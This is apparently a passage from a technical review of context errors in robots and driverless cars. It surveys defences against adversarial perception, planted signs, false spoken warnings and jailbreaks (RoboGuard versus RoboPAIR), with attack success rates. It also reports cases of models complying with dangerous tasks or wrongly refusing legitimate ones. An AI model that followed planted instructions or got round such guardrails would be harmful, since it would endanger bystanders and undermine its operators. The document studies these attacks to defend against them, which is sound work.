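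The false-alarm rates again apply to parts of a scene. If an image had 50 regions and their errors were independent, a rate of 1% per region would produce at least one false alarm in about 40% of images. An altered object can also cause a false alarm about something near it. When Li and colleagues altered a horse so that the detector mislabelled it, the system flagged the correctly labelled person beside it. They found this rare, but it means a warning can point to the wrong object.

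A single image may also not show whether an object labelled "person" directly ahead of a car is someone crossing while the car waits or a vehicle that the software has mislabelled. The object's movement over several images can distinguish the two. When Man and colleagues compared the methods on driving videos, PercepGuard caught 98% of attacks with a 5% false alarm rate, a better balance than Li and colleagues' system achieved.

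Language models can make similar comparisons without a separate network for each label. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024) gives examples in which a stop sign turns into a speed-limit sign after three images, or the car ahead is suddenly labelled a stop sign. These case studies don't establish how often the method works.

The GuardAI report proposes a simpler check that compares the output of two programs processing the same image. One draws boxes around objects and the other labels every pixel. If most pixels inside a box labelled "car" have a different label, the two disagree. Pikoulis and colleagues report that agreement often fell sharply under attack, but they give no detection rates. The two programs use the same image and often share part of the same network, so they are more likely than two different sensors to make the same mistakes.

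To catch context errors, a scene check has to learn how objects are usually positioned relative to each other, as well as which ones appear together. Trucks and traffic lights often share city streets, so a check that had learned only which objects appear together would not flag a traffic light lying on a truck.

### Camera, lidar and sound

A picture of a truck can fool software that uses the camera, while the lidar measures only a flat panel.

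*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) demonstrates this on a real Volkswagen ID.3, using one model for camera images and another for lidar data. As the car approached a poster, the camera model classified it as a truck, while the lidar model didn't classify it as any kind of vehicle. The monitor raised a safety flag when the poster entered a zone around the car that the software recalculated as the car moved. Limiting the check to this zone should avoid many alarms about distant objects, but a demonstration with one poster can't show how many alarms remain.

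Sensors can also agree when the robot has misread the context. A camera and a lidar would both correctly detect the traffic light on the truck, but their agreement would not help the robot determine whether the light controls traffic.

False alarms arise because even working sensors differ in what they can detect. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) examined about 400,000 real objects in three driving datasets. They found that 16.8% of traffic cones were detected only by the camera, compared with 2.9% of trucks. A rule that required both the camera and the lidar to detect every object would raise an alarm for about one cone in six. Detections by the camera alone were most common at 10 to 30 metres, and the lidar had a greater advantage behind the car than in front. The threshold for disagreement should therefore depend on the object's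 type, distance and direction.

Equipment faults also cause disagreements. If a knock tilts the camera, the objects it detects no longer line up with those the lidar detects. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) recommends comparing sensors to find this kind of calibration fault, and checking timestamps to find old or missing images. An image that is half a second old misplaces someone walking at 1.5 metres per second by 0.75 metres.

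Extra sensors also cost money, and *TRIM* (2026) observes that installing them only for monitoring isn't always worthwhile. *AD$^2$* (2026) instead proposes comparing the output of cameras whose views overlap. Many vehicles already have such cameras, but fog or glare can affect all the cameras on a vehicle at once.

Some designers combine the sensors' results instead of using disagreement as a warning. Pikoulis and colleagues tested this on DroneVehicle, a collection of ordinary and infrared aerial images of vehicles, after adding noise to the images. If the boxes marking vehicles in the two types of image overlapped enough, the software kept one of them. Otherwise, it kept both.

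| Camera | Share of detections that were correct | Share of objects detected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60% | 60% |
| Infrared | 66% | 91% |
| Combined | 52% | 93% |

Combining the cameras found slightly more objects than using infrared alone, but nearly half of the combined detections were wrong. The software kept any object that either camera reported, so it had no way to reject a mistake. Pikoulis and colleagues tested only disturbed images, so it is unclear how many wrong detections the method would add in normal conditions.

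Sound could supply evidence from outside the camera's view. If a robot labels a hallway "busy" while its microphone picks up a fire alarm, the sound conflicts with the label. A weekly test of the fire alarm would be a typical false positive. The sensor studies described here used cameras, lidar, radar and infrared, so they give no error rates for sound.

### Maps and location

A map that lists fixed traffic lights could help with the truck, because a light where the map has none may not control traffic. But temporary lights at roadworks are missing from the map too, and drivers must obey them. Maps can also be wrong, as the mislabelled lane edge in the Cruise crash shows.

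The robot must also know where it is, or it will consult the wrong part of the map. Satellite positioning can be several metres off near tall buildings, and attackers can falsify it. The GuardAI project therefore compares the robot's camera images with satellite photographs to correct its estimated position. On recorded drives in Michigan, the method reduced a starting error of 5 metres by 71% on one route and by 50% on another. On the second route, it reduced a starting error of 15 metres by only about a fifth, leaving the estimate roughly 12 metres off, which could place the car on the wrong street.

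Pikoulis and colleagues also tested the method on three images from a real drone, after deliberately adding errors to its recorded position. The method reduced these errors from 7.5 to 5.6 metres, from 7.3 to 0.9 metres and from 8.7 to 3.3 metres. These results are preliminary and concern position, not context.

Map data can also remove false alarms. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests monitors that check whether a driving model's written reasoning matches the path it plans. In one example, a monitor given only the path relative to the car flagged a mismatch, but a monitor also given the path relative to the lane correctly found none. With the language model Opus 5.5 as the judge, adding lane data raised the F1 score from 0.61 to 0.82. A much smaller model with lane data scored 0.71, higher than Opus 5.5 without it, so lane data mattered more than model size in this test. This check covers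 more of the situation than an object label does, but a robot's reasoning can match its plan even when it has misread the context.

### A fire drill missing from the schedule

In the earlier example of an alarm in the hallway, the robot's model gave "drill" 0.55, "real emergency" 0.35 and "shift change" 0.10. Suppose the robot labels the scene "drill", then checks the building schedule, which lists no drill for that day.

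The label may be wrong because there is a real fire. The schedule may be wrong because nobody entered the drill or because the managers wanted it to be a surprise. The disagreement fits all of these explanations. To weigh them, the designer needs to know how often the schedule omits a drill. If *m* is the share of drills that it omits, and the scores are well calibrated, the probability of a drill becomes:

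P(drill, given none listed) = 0.55*m* / (0.55*m* + 0.35 + 0.10)

This treats the schedule as always blank when there is no drill, and assumes that unlisted drills look like listed ones.

| Drills missing from the schedule | Drill | Real emergency | Shift change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 69% | 20% |
| 50% | 38% | 48% | 14% |
| 80% | 49% | 39% | 11% |

If the schedule lists nearly every drill, the robot should change its reading to "real emergency". If the schedule omits most drills, "drill" remains the most likely reading, though by a smaller margin. The same disagreement can therefore support either label, depending on the share of drills the schedule lists, which many hospitals have probably never measured.

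A third signal may help. A fire panel in test mode would suggest a drill, while several triggered smoke detectors on the panel would suggest a fire. For sensors, *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) suggests predicting the current scene from earlier data. If the camera differs more from the prediction than the radar does, the camera is more likely to be at fault. This test is reasonable for a sensor that breaks during an uneventful drive, but less suitable for the start of an evacuation, when even an accurate sensor should differ from the prediction because the scene has changed.

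### Unusual scenes that are real

The main objection to cross-checks is that a check that has learned what is usual will tend to flag emergencies even when the robot has read them correctly. Emergencies are rare and often combine things that don't normally appear together, such as hospital beds in a car park or crowds walking down a road. As with calibration error, a low average false-alarm rate can hide the problem because evacuations are such a small share of all scenes.

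To make false alarms less dangerous, Man and colleagues recommend that PercepGuard report an anomaly to the planning software rather than tell it to ignore the object. If PercepGuard wrongly flags a person on the road as misclassified, the car can then slow down instead of treating the road as empty. This does not reduce the number of false alarms.

They also suggest training different networks for different settings, such as residential streets and motorways, because the same objects move differently in each. That works if the car can get the setting from a map. The approach is circular if a robot must decide whether it is in an evacuation before it can choose the network that checks for one.

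Another response is to record scenes that the anomaly monitor doesn't recognise, as the Volkswagen in *Connected Dependability Cage* does, so that engineers can add them to the training data. This should reduce repeated false alarms, although the monitor would still flag the first evacuation as abnormal.

The most promising reply is to rely on physical limits where possible, because they hold in rare scenes too. A bed in a car park is unusual but possible, whereas a pedestrian moving at 40 miles per hour is impossible in any context. In *PhySense*, Yu, Li and colleagues combine several kinds of reasoning about consistency to detect mislabelled objects. But physical limits can't always distinguish one situation from another, since people may walk down the same stairs at the same speed in a drill and in a fire.

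## Deliberately misleading signs, speech and instructions

A robot can read a sign or hear an announcement correctly and still get its context wrong if the words are false or come from someone with no authority over it. Suppose a voice in a hospital hallway says, "The east wing is closed. Leave the trolley here." The speaker could be the robot's operator giving an order, a nurse talking to a porter about another trolley, or a stranger who wants the supplies. The transcript would be the same in each case, so the robot needs to know where the words came from before it can decide what to do.

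*Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (2026) lists following a bystander among the main decision risks for robots that act on sound. Written words raise the same problem, which Chang, Xue and colleagues call *trust boundary confusion* in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026). A robot receives both genuine and planted warnings as pixels, which don't show who put them there. Ignoring all signs would also be unsafe. A sign that reads "turn right" might direct a car around a roadblock, advertise a car park or lead the car off a cliff. Chang and colleagues therefore classify signs by their consequences. A sign is helpful if following it keeps the robot within its safety constraints, even when that overrides the user. It is misleading if it makes the robot break those constraints or abandon the user's instruction without good reason.

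### Establishing who is speaking

The most direct defence is authentication, which means accepting orders only through a channel that identifies the sender, such as a tablet with a login. This shows who gave an order but not whether the order is safe. It also can't cover warnings, which often come from strangers. If a visitor without a login shouts that a child is behind the robot, the robot should still stop.

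The software can also label each input with its origin, such as "verified operator" or "unknown speaker", before the model receives it. The robot can then treat words from the scene as information rather than instructions. It may use "the east wing is closed" as evidence about the building, but it doesn't have to obey an instruction to leave the trolley. For risky actions, it can ask the operator to confirm through a channel that people in the hallway can't use.

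Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, tested how much it matters whether a robot receives its operator's commands separately from other speech. Four VLMs controlled a simulated home robot, choosing from 25 actions after receiving an image, a task and a transcript of nearby speech. The researchers added false safety warnings to the transcript and counted how often the robot stopped. When the operator's commands and everyone else's speech arrived in one transcript, the average stop rate was between 7% and 12%, depending on the model. When the operator's commands came through a separate text channel, the rate fell to between 2% and 4%.

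Labelling the speakers was less reliable. It reduced forced stops from 12% to 5% for InternVL3.5, made almost no difference for GPT-5-Nano, and was followed by slightly more stops for Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3-VL. A label is just more text in the prompt, and the model may give it little weight. The averages also include many weak warnings. In longer conversations, the success rate reached 98% under the worst conditions.

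### Using signs without obeying all of them

Chang and colleagues handle signs with three calls to a VLM. The first lists all the text and symbols in the image. The second compares this list with the user's instruction and the safety norms of the setting, then classifies the text as helpful or misleading. The third writes the plan, following the text instead of the user's instruction if the text is helpful. If the text is misleading, the model is instructed to disregard it.

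The tests covered seven models and mostly used an agent that edits photographs. The table gives the share of cases in which each model's plan moved closer to the words in the image than to the user's instruction. A good system would score near 0% for misleading words and near 100% for helpful ones.

| Model | No defence: misleading / helpful | Three calls: misleading / helpful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% / 65.0% | 0.7% / 99.0% |
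| GPT-5 | 0.0% / 3.7% | 0.0% / 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% / 45.3% | 0.7% / 100.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% / 9.3% | 3.3% / 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 1.5% / 2.0% | 0.7% / 90.0% |
| InternVL3 (8B) | 3.0% / 5.0% | 2.3% / 91.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL (7B) | 0.0% / 3.0% | 0.0% / 38.0% |

Without a defence, GPT-5 never followed misleading words, but it also ignored nearly all the helpful ones. It would have scored perfectly on a test that counted only successful attacks. When Chang and colleagues used a simple filter to remove every embedded instruction before GPT-4o made its plan, the model followed neither the misleading instructions nor the helpful ones.

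Each of the first two calls did much worse without the other. Listing the words without judging them raised the misleading rate from 5.5% to 36.0% for Gemini and from 11.5% to 29.1% for Claude, possibly because copying a sign into the prompt gives it more influence than it had in the picture. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026) found that text contradicting an image easily sways VLMs, with performance falling by more than 48% on average after one round of persuasion. Judging the words without first listing them made Gemini and Claude ignore almost every helpful sign.

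Results for a simulated household robot were broadly similar. Chang and colleagues also tested the method on a real robot arm. In one demonstration, a user told the arm to put a toy rabbit in a box, although a handwritten note warned that the paint was still wet. The unprotected robot ignored the note, while the protected one alerted the user. In another, words on a nearby artwork made the unprotected robot refuse a legitimate request, but the protected robot completed it. These were single cases, so they don't establish an error rate.

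The second call makes an either-or decision, so if it misclassifies a planted sign as a genuine warning, the plan follows the sign and drops the user's instruction altogether. Chang and colleagues note that official-sounding wording may influence this decision, as it does with people. The method was also much weaker against images that an attacker had optimised with full access to the model. Misleading instructions still succeeded in 34% to 56% of those cases, although such attacks are less practical against a physical robot than against photo-editing software. The method also takes longer because it uses three calls instead of one.

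### RoboGuard

Knowing the source of an instruction doesn't help if an authorised user asks for something dangerous. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a system that checks the robot's plan regardless of what the user said. It uses a second language model that never receives the user's words, so a cleverly phrased request can't influence it directly.

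Before the robot starts work, a designer gives this protected model a description of the robot's abilities and a few general rules. The tests used three rules: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone and avoid hazardous areas. During operation, the model also receives a map of the regions the robot can reach, the routes between them and the objects in each. It reasons step by step about what each rule means in the current scene, then writes the result as a constraint in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events.

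For example, if the hospital robot's map shows people leaving through the corridor by the stairs, the rule against harming anyone might become:

φ₁ = G ¬goto(stair_corridor)

G means "at all times" and ¬ means "not", so the robot must never go to that corridor. RoboGuard joins the constraints from all *n* rules into one:

φ_safe = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ

The symbol ∧ means "and", so a plan has to satisfy every constraint. Software that uses no language model converts φ_safe into a finite-state machine, a set of safe and unsafe states with rules for moving between them. It then feeds in the robot's planned actions one at a time. If the machine finishes in a safe state, the robot may carry out the plan. Otherwise, RoboGuard substitutes a plan that satisfies the constraints. A delivery route through the stair corridor would fail at the step where the robot enters the corridor.

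Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the resulting plan always satisfies φ_safe. The proof does not cover whether φ_safe contains the right constraints, so the whole system can still fail if the protected model omits a necessary one. In some tests, for instance, the model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool.

The RoboGuard tests covered seven kinds of harmful task, such as blocking an emergency exit or colliding with a person. Each task had ten wordings, and each wording was tried in three randomised environments, giving 210 trials per attack. RoboPAIR is an automated tool that searches for prompts that bypass a model's safety training. In the table, an attack counts as a success if the robot's final plan was harmful.

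| Attack | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Request inside a prepared template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared against the unguarded robot | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, run against the guarded robot | Not applicable | 2.5% |
| The same, with access to the map | Not applicable | 2.9% |
| The same, with access to the constraints | Not applicable | 3.8% |
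| The same, with access to both | Not applicable | 5.2% |

The main result is that RoboGuard cut the attack success rate from 92.3% to 2.3% without blocking any of the safe tasks. The protected model's reasoning contributed a lot to this. In the office-building tests, removing it raised the attack success rate from 4.3% to 12.8%.

Detectors often do worse against attackers who know how the detectors work, as PercepGuard did. RoboGuard's failure rate roughly doubled when attackers had full access, but remained low. However, these attackers all used the same tool, and although they could see the map, they could change only the instruction.

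On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard blocked all 35 harmful requests, all of which had worked without it, and allowed all ten safe tasks. With so few attempts, its true failure rate on harmful requests could still plausibly be as high as 8%. Real trials are still useful because several of the defences listed in the survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) have been tested only in simulation.

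RoboGuard's tests used GPT-4o for both the planner and the protected model. Newer models don't seem to have removed the need for such a check. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) tested current models, including GPT-6 Sol and Opus 5.5, on five unsafe tasks and concluded that a model's refusals in text do not carry over when it controls a robot. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) reused RoboGuard's 70 harmful requests and found that an unprotected planner failed on 98.6% of them. That result supports the figure for robots without RoboGuard, but it isn't an independent test of RoboGuard.

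### When the description of the scene is false

RoboGuard assigns a context from the robot's map, so it inherits any mistakes in that map. In one of the real trials, the researchers told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard allowed the robot to explore. Once the robot's sensors had added a person to the map, RoboGuard wrote a constraint that kept the robot away from them. It might never have written that constraint if the sensors had mislabelled the person as a coat stand. Ravichandran and colleagues accept that a badly compromised map would cause safety failures and that preventing this requires separate safeguards for perception. Kim and colleagues similarly criticise plan checks in general for often assuming that the safety requirements are complete and correct.

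Arab48's *ثغرات في ذكاء الروبوتات* (2026), a news report in Arabic, describes a test by a US company that assesses robot safety. Five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each controlled a pair of robot arms with three cameras. The company gave them five dangerous tasks, such as pouring water into a toaster, and ran 900 trials. The models attempted the task in 27% of trials with accurate images, about 88% with blurred images and 97% with images altered to disguise the dangerous objects.

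Blurring was almost as harmful as deception, so a dirty lens could stop the models from responding cautiously even without an attacker. Blur should be easier to detect than deliberate alteration, because software can measure it and keep the robot from acting on a poor image, while an altered image may be perfectly sharp.

*Physical Agentic AI* (2026) tested that kind of refusal on a simulated team of robots. The researchers introduced eight faults into the perception data, such as a missing coordinate for the robot's destination. When the safety rules were only in the language model's prompt, the software sent out all eight faulty commands. When a separate program enforced the rules, it blocked all eight, although with so few faults the true blocking rate could be as low as 68%. A program can easily detect a missing coordinate, but a false coordinate that looked normal would pass the same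 check.

### Misheard commands

A spoken command can mislead a robot even when the speaker doesn't intend it to. *When Robots Mishear Us* simulated speech-recognition errors in instructions from two existing robot safety tests, SafeAgentBench and POEX. These errors could lead the tested models to accept and carry out harmful instructions. Some errors made a sentence's meaning more ambiguous but preserved its structure, so it could still look like an ordinary command.

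Other studies suggest that mishearing is common, though they didn't test robots. *SpeechGym* (2026) gave voice-service agents the same tasks in speech and in text. The agents used a wrong value, such as a misheard digit in an order number, in 32% of spoken runs and 2% of written ones. Their usual mistake was to choose the right action but fill in the wrong detail. A hospital robot that made the same mistake would plan a delivery correctly but send it to the wrong ward.

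More reasoning may not correct these mistakes. Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, found that giving language models more time to reason repaired almost all the damage from typing errors but none of the damage from spoken input. A robot may therefore do better to check with the speaker. *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (2026) proposes validating spoken drone commands, asking for confirmation and giving clear feedback before carrying them out. It warns that differences in accent can increase errors, so some operators would have to confirm more often than others.

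*VoiceGuard* (2026) applies a similar approach to a robotic arm on a wheelchair. Its software turns each spoken request into a structured proposal and checks it before the arm moves. The stop command skips both steps and runs on the device. It stopped the arm every time in the tests, but the speakers were laboratory staff using a fixed arrangement of objects, not wheelchair users at home.

Confirmation protects against mishearing only if the right person answers. If the hallway robot asks, "Should I leave the trolley here?" and accepts the next voice it hears, the stranger can say yes.

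### Why confidence is weak evidence against deception

A confidence score estimates how often similar readings have been right in the past. Suppose the hospital robot has labelled 100 scenes "evacuation" with a confidence of 0.95, and 95 of them were real, so its score is perfectly calibrated. If someone then stages 100 convincing false evacuations, the robot gives each one 0.95 too. Only 95 of the 200 scenes are real, so its accuracy has fallen to 47.5% while its confidence has stayed the same.

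Conformal prediction is also vulnerable, because an attacker can choose scenes that are unlike the calibration scenes and on which the robot is confidently wrong. A high score shows only that the scene looks convincing, though a low score is still a reason for caution because a clumsy deception may lower it.

Agreement between signals can also be misleading if one person controls them all. Steinberg and Gal found that the models treated different false warnings as confirming one another, although every warning arrived through the same unverified transcript. A better check uses a signal that the speaker can't easily control. Someone who shouts "fire" in the hallway, for example, would also have to trigger the smoke detectors before the fire panel showed an alarm. The models already did something like this with the camera, and seldom stopped for a hazard that the image could contradict, but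 some hazards aren't visible.

### Forcing a robot to stop or ask

If a robot stops whenever it is uncertain, an attacker can cause harm just by making it uncertain, without getting it to do anything dangerous. A halted delivery robot can delay medicine or block an escape route even when the safeguard works as designed.

Steinberg and Gal tried to prevent forced stops by changing the robot's standing instructions. Different versions told the model to distrust all audio, obey only a registered voice, look for confirmation in the image, or become cautious without stopping. Every version that reduced forced stops also made the robot respond less to genuine hazards, and the version that prevented the most stops eliminated that response. Some robots that no longer stopped got stuck acknowledging the warnings or raised false alerts, so they still didn't complete their tasks. The instructions could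 also disrupt tasks when there was no false warning. In those trials, Qwen3-VL chose an action that didn't advance its task between 10% and 60% of the time, depending on the version.

Attackers can also exploit a robot's requests for help. If the robot consults its operator about every ambiguous scene, anyone who can make a scene ambiguous can take up the operator's time, and an overloaded operator may miss a real emergency.

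Steinberg and Gal conclude that designers should change the robot's architecture instead of its prompt, so that unverified speech doesn't go directly to the model that selects actions. For example, a hospital could let anyone briefly stop the robot by shouting, but let only the fire panel or an authenticated operator change its context to "evacuation". A stranger who shouted could still interrupt a delivery but not redirect it.

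## Limiting movement while the context is in doubt

A robot can act safely while its context is uncertain if some action suits every context it can't rule out. When the alarm sounds in the hospital hallway, for example, the robot may have to allow for a drill, a real emergency and a shift change.

| Action | Drill | Real emergency | Shift change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on at walking pace | Gets in people's way | Endangers people | Too fast for a crowd |
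| Slow down and keep to one side | Gets in people's way | Narrows the escape route | Suitable |
| Stop in place | Gets in people's way | Blocks the escape route | Minor nuisance |
| Wait in an empty side room | Suitable | Suitable | Late delivery |

Waiting in a side room is the only action acceptable in all three contexts, so the robot can go there without choosing between them. This could also reduce how often it asks for help, because a robot with several contexts in its prediction set would need to ask only when no available action suited all of them. The protection still depends on the list of contexts, because the robot will drive towards a fire in the side room if the list doesn't allow for one there.

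*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, applies the same reasoning to a vehicle that may cut in ahead of a driverless car. The driverless car has to plan for both possibilities, even if a cut-in is unlikely. Similarly, when something blocks the car's view, the area that counts as safe shrinks to allow for a hidden hazard.

As more contexts remain possible, fewer actions suit all of them, and eventually there may be none that do. *RCSP* (2026) uses a weaker rule that keeps the robot moving. Its planner simulates several possible futures for each movement and scores the movement by its worst outcomes. If a planner averaged the worst ten of 100 futures, for example, a single collision would have only a tenth of the weight in that average, and the robot might still choose that movement.

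The robot can also postpone the choice. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (2026) describes contingency games, in which the robot plans a path for each scenario, but all the paths share the same commands until the time when it expects the uncertainty to end. AESOP's recovery paths share their first commands for a similar reason. Estimating when the uncertainty will end is difficult. If the hallway robot expects an answer from the fire panel in two seconds and gets it in ten, it will reach the point where the paths divide without knowing which to follow.

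### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping is the usual fallback, but a stopped robot can get in people's way. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects incidents in which driverless vehicles caused harm or disruption by stopping. After a shooting in Austin, Texas, that killed three people and sent 14 to hospital, a driverless car reportedly stopped in the road and blocked an ambulance crew until first responders steered it away. In 2025, a food delivery robot hesitated while crossing a road and held up a fire engine. These incidents come from press reports and public records, so they don't show how often such stops occur.

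A fallback can also affect many vehicles at once. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked its narrow streets. During severe weather in Austin the following year, several driverless cars pulled over as designed but partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp.

On a motorway, where a car stops matters as much as the decision to stop. *Automated vehicles* (2026) observes that stopping in a traffic lane is usually not considered safe, while the hard shoulder usually carries the least risk. Moving off again is also risky, because other drivers may expect the car to stay put. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) therefore argues that a stop made without analysing the surroundings shouldn't be called a "minimal risk manoeuvre".

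An immediate stop can be hazardous when a robot is balancing, bearing a load or in physical contact with something, according to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026). A humanoid robot falls over if someone cuts its power, so Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, use a separate controller to bring it to a stable standing pose. They call a state stoppable if this controller would succeed from there with at least a chosen probability. A neural network estimates that probability while the robot works and triggers the stop early if the estimate falls too low. Sun and colleagues limit the method to a known task and environment because safe behaviour depends heavily on context.

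The robot may need to know its context to choose a safe fallback, which makes the problem circular. After the Cruise collision, staying still would have been right whether the impact was to the front or the side, whereas the car in Austin needed to get out of the way. Designers can reduce the problem by choosing waiting places in advance that suit many contexts. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) suggests empty flat roofs for drones and vacant road shoulders for cars. Its method plans a route to them that avoids areas whose description suggests danger.

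*SCRAMPPI* (2026) accepts a path only if the robot could reach a recovery area within a fixed time from every point along it. *CoCoNav* (2026), a system for robots in crowds, checks a small set of manoeuvres such as holding, slowing and braking, and doesn't assume that braking is safe. If no manoeuvre passes, the robot brakes anyway, but the software records whether braking met the safety test.

### Control barrier functions

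Instead of stopping, a robot can keep working in the area it considers safe and stay out of the rest. A *control barrier function* enforces this by limiting how fast the robot may approach the edge. Let *h* be the robot's distance from the edge of the safe area, positive inside and negative outside. In its simplest form, the rule is:

dh/dt ≥ −α*h*

Here dh/dt is the rate at which the distance changes, and α is a positive number that sets how quickly the robot may approach the edge. If α is 0.25 per second, a robot 2 metres away may approach at up to 0.5 metres per second. At 0.4 metres the limit falls to 0.1 metres per second, and at the edge it reaches zero. The robot can still move along the edge or away from it.

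The software checks each command the planner proposes against the rule and replaces any that breaks it with the closest command that complies. The planner can therefore be a language model, a VLA or a person with a joystick. However, the rule enforces whatever boundary it is given, so someone or something has to set that boundary correctly.

### How CORE draws the boundary

Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, built a system called CORE that draws the boundary from camera images. Several of them had also worked on RoboGuard, which starts from a map, whereas CORE needs no map or list of local rules. It works in four steps:

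1. A VLM receives an image and general safety instructions. It names the relevant objects and surfaces, then lists safe and unsafe regions using four relations: *on* a surface, *near* an object, *around* a hazard or person, and *between* objects that form a barrier.
2. A segmentation model finds the pixels that belong to each object or surface. For "around", the software widens the object's outline, and for "between", it fills the gaps. It then removes the unsafe pixels from the safe ones.
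3. Depth measurements place these pixels on a floor map with cells 0.2 metres wide. The software counts the safe and unsafe points that fall in each cell.
4. Cells with a high enough share of safe points form the safe area, and a control barrier function keeps the robot inside it.

For example, if the VLM sees a line of traffic cones, it might list "on the floor" as safe and "between the cones" as unsafe. A collision check would let the robot drive through a wide gap between two cones, but CORE blocks it. The VLM's context assignment consists of the regions it lists, so it never has to give the whole scene a label such as "restricted area".

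### Counting repeated observations

CORE estimates the probability that a cell is safe from the points collected there:

P(safe) = n_safe / (n_safe + n_unsafe)

If a cell has seven safe observations and three unsafe ones, the safe share is 0.7, and with a threshold of 0.8 the robot would stay out. Disagreement between observations therefore restricts the robot's movement, even though CORE doesn't use a confidence score from the VLM. A higher threshold makes the robot more cautious but also keeps it out of more of the floor. Ravichandran and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 in their tests, so the same cell would have counted as safe.

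Suppose the VLM overlooks a wet-floor sign in ten successive images, each of which adds one safe point to the cell. The estimate is 10/10, or 1, which passes any threshold. The formula counts ten repetitions of one mistake as ten pieces of evidence. A high count may also come from only a few images, because a single image can add several points to the same cell.

Earlier mistakes also delay the correction. If the VLM then detects the sign and each new image adds one unsafe point, the estimate falls below 0.8 after three images (10/13) and below 0.5 after 11.

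### What CORE's guarantee assumes

Ravichandran and colleagues recognise that a hazard the VLM misses in one image is likely to be hard to detect in the next. They allow for this in a separate calculation of how often the robot will enter an undetected unsafe area. In it, they can set aside a share of contexts, γ, in which the VLM may fail completely. For the remaining contexts, they assume a cautious detection rate of 75%, although the VLM correctly identified unsafe regions in 85% of test images.

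They then worked out how many readings the robot gets before it reaches a hazard. It covers 4 metres at 0.35 metres per second in about 11 seconds, enough for three readings of about three seconds each. If the errors were independent, the chance of missing the hazard all three times would be 0.25³, or about 1.6%. The full calculation is stricter because it also accounts for how close the robot gets before detecting the hazard. It guarantees that at least 90% of journeys will stay safe.

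The guarantee depends heavily on γ. The main text reserves a third of the permitted risk for contexts in which the VLM fails completely, but the appendix sets γ to zero, which is described there as not conservative. If the assumed 25% of misses all occurred in the same contexts, the guarantee would fall to 75%. Slowing down wouldn't help in those contexts, because the VLM would make the same mistake in every reading. Halving the speed would give the robot seven readings, which would almost eliminate misses if they were independent.

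The timing is also optimistic. In CORE's measurements, the VLM took 4.37 seconds on average and the mapping step another 0.75, so only two readings would fit if the steps ran one after the other. If errors were independent, the chance of missing both times would be 6.3%, still below 10%, so repeated errors are a more serious weakness than the timing.

CORE also assumes that it detects an unsafe area before the robot enters it, and that a map update never suddenly marks the robot's own position as unsafe. Standing still then always satisfies the barrier rule. The assumption holds for a line of cones, which is already there when the robot approaches, but not for an evacuation, because the alarm can immediately turn the floor under the robot into an escape route. If the robot were then 1 metre outside the safe area, the rule with α at 0.25 would require it to move back at no less than 0.25 metres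 per second, and it might have no route.

Nearby hazards cause a similar difficulty. CORE ignores measurements within 3 metres because close objects block the camera's view and make the VLM's answers less reliable. Someone who steps out of a doorway 2 metres ahead might not appear on the map in time, so the robot would still need an ordinary collision check.

### What the tests of CORE found

The tests simulated a warehouse, a hospital and a residential area. In six tasks, the planned route led somewhere unsafe, such as past a line of cones, within a metre of a working forklift or close to a person in the hospital. In another six, it was safe. Ravichandran and colleagues ran each task five times.

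The experiments compared CORE with three alternatives that used the same barrier method. The "oracle" version received the correct rules in advance. The "no context" version used rules that a language model had written before seeing the scene, and the geometric version only avoided obstacles.

| Method | Safe tasks completed | Unsafe plans prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
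| CORE | 29 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| No context | 28 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| Geometric | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The claim that CORE prevents unsafe plans "nearly five times more" than baselines without contextual reasoning is based on counts of 28 and 5. The first is 5.6 times the second, an increase of 4.6 times. The rules written in advance worked mainly for prominent warning signs. CORE succeeded in two fewer runs than the oracle, so inferring the rules from images lowered success only slightly in these tests.

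In the failures caused by missing context, the VLM did not detect a hazard until it was too late. In one run, it listed a rubbish bin and a table but not the wet-floor sign visible in the same image. Another failure came from noisy depth measurements, which produced false obstacles.

Ravichandran and colleagues present the 93% success rate on unsafe tasks as support for their 90% guarantee. But with only 30 runs, the true rate could plausibly be from 78% to 99%. The tasks also cover a narrow range of contexts. The paper opens with the example of a hallway during an emergency, but none of the 12 tasks includes this situation, and each unsafe task has a visible object or surface that reveals the danger. The results are therefore good evidence about how the system handles visible hazards such as wet floors and forklifts, but much weaker evidence about whether it can tell a drill from a real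 fire.

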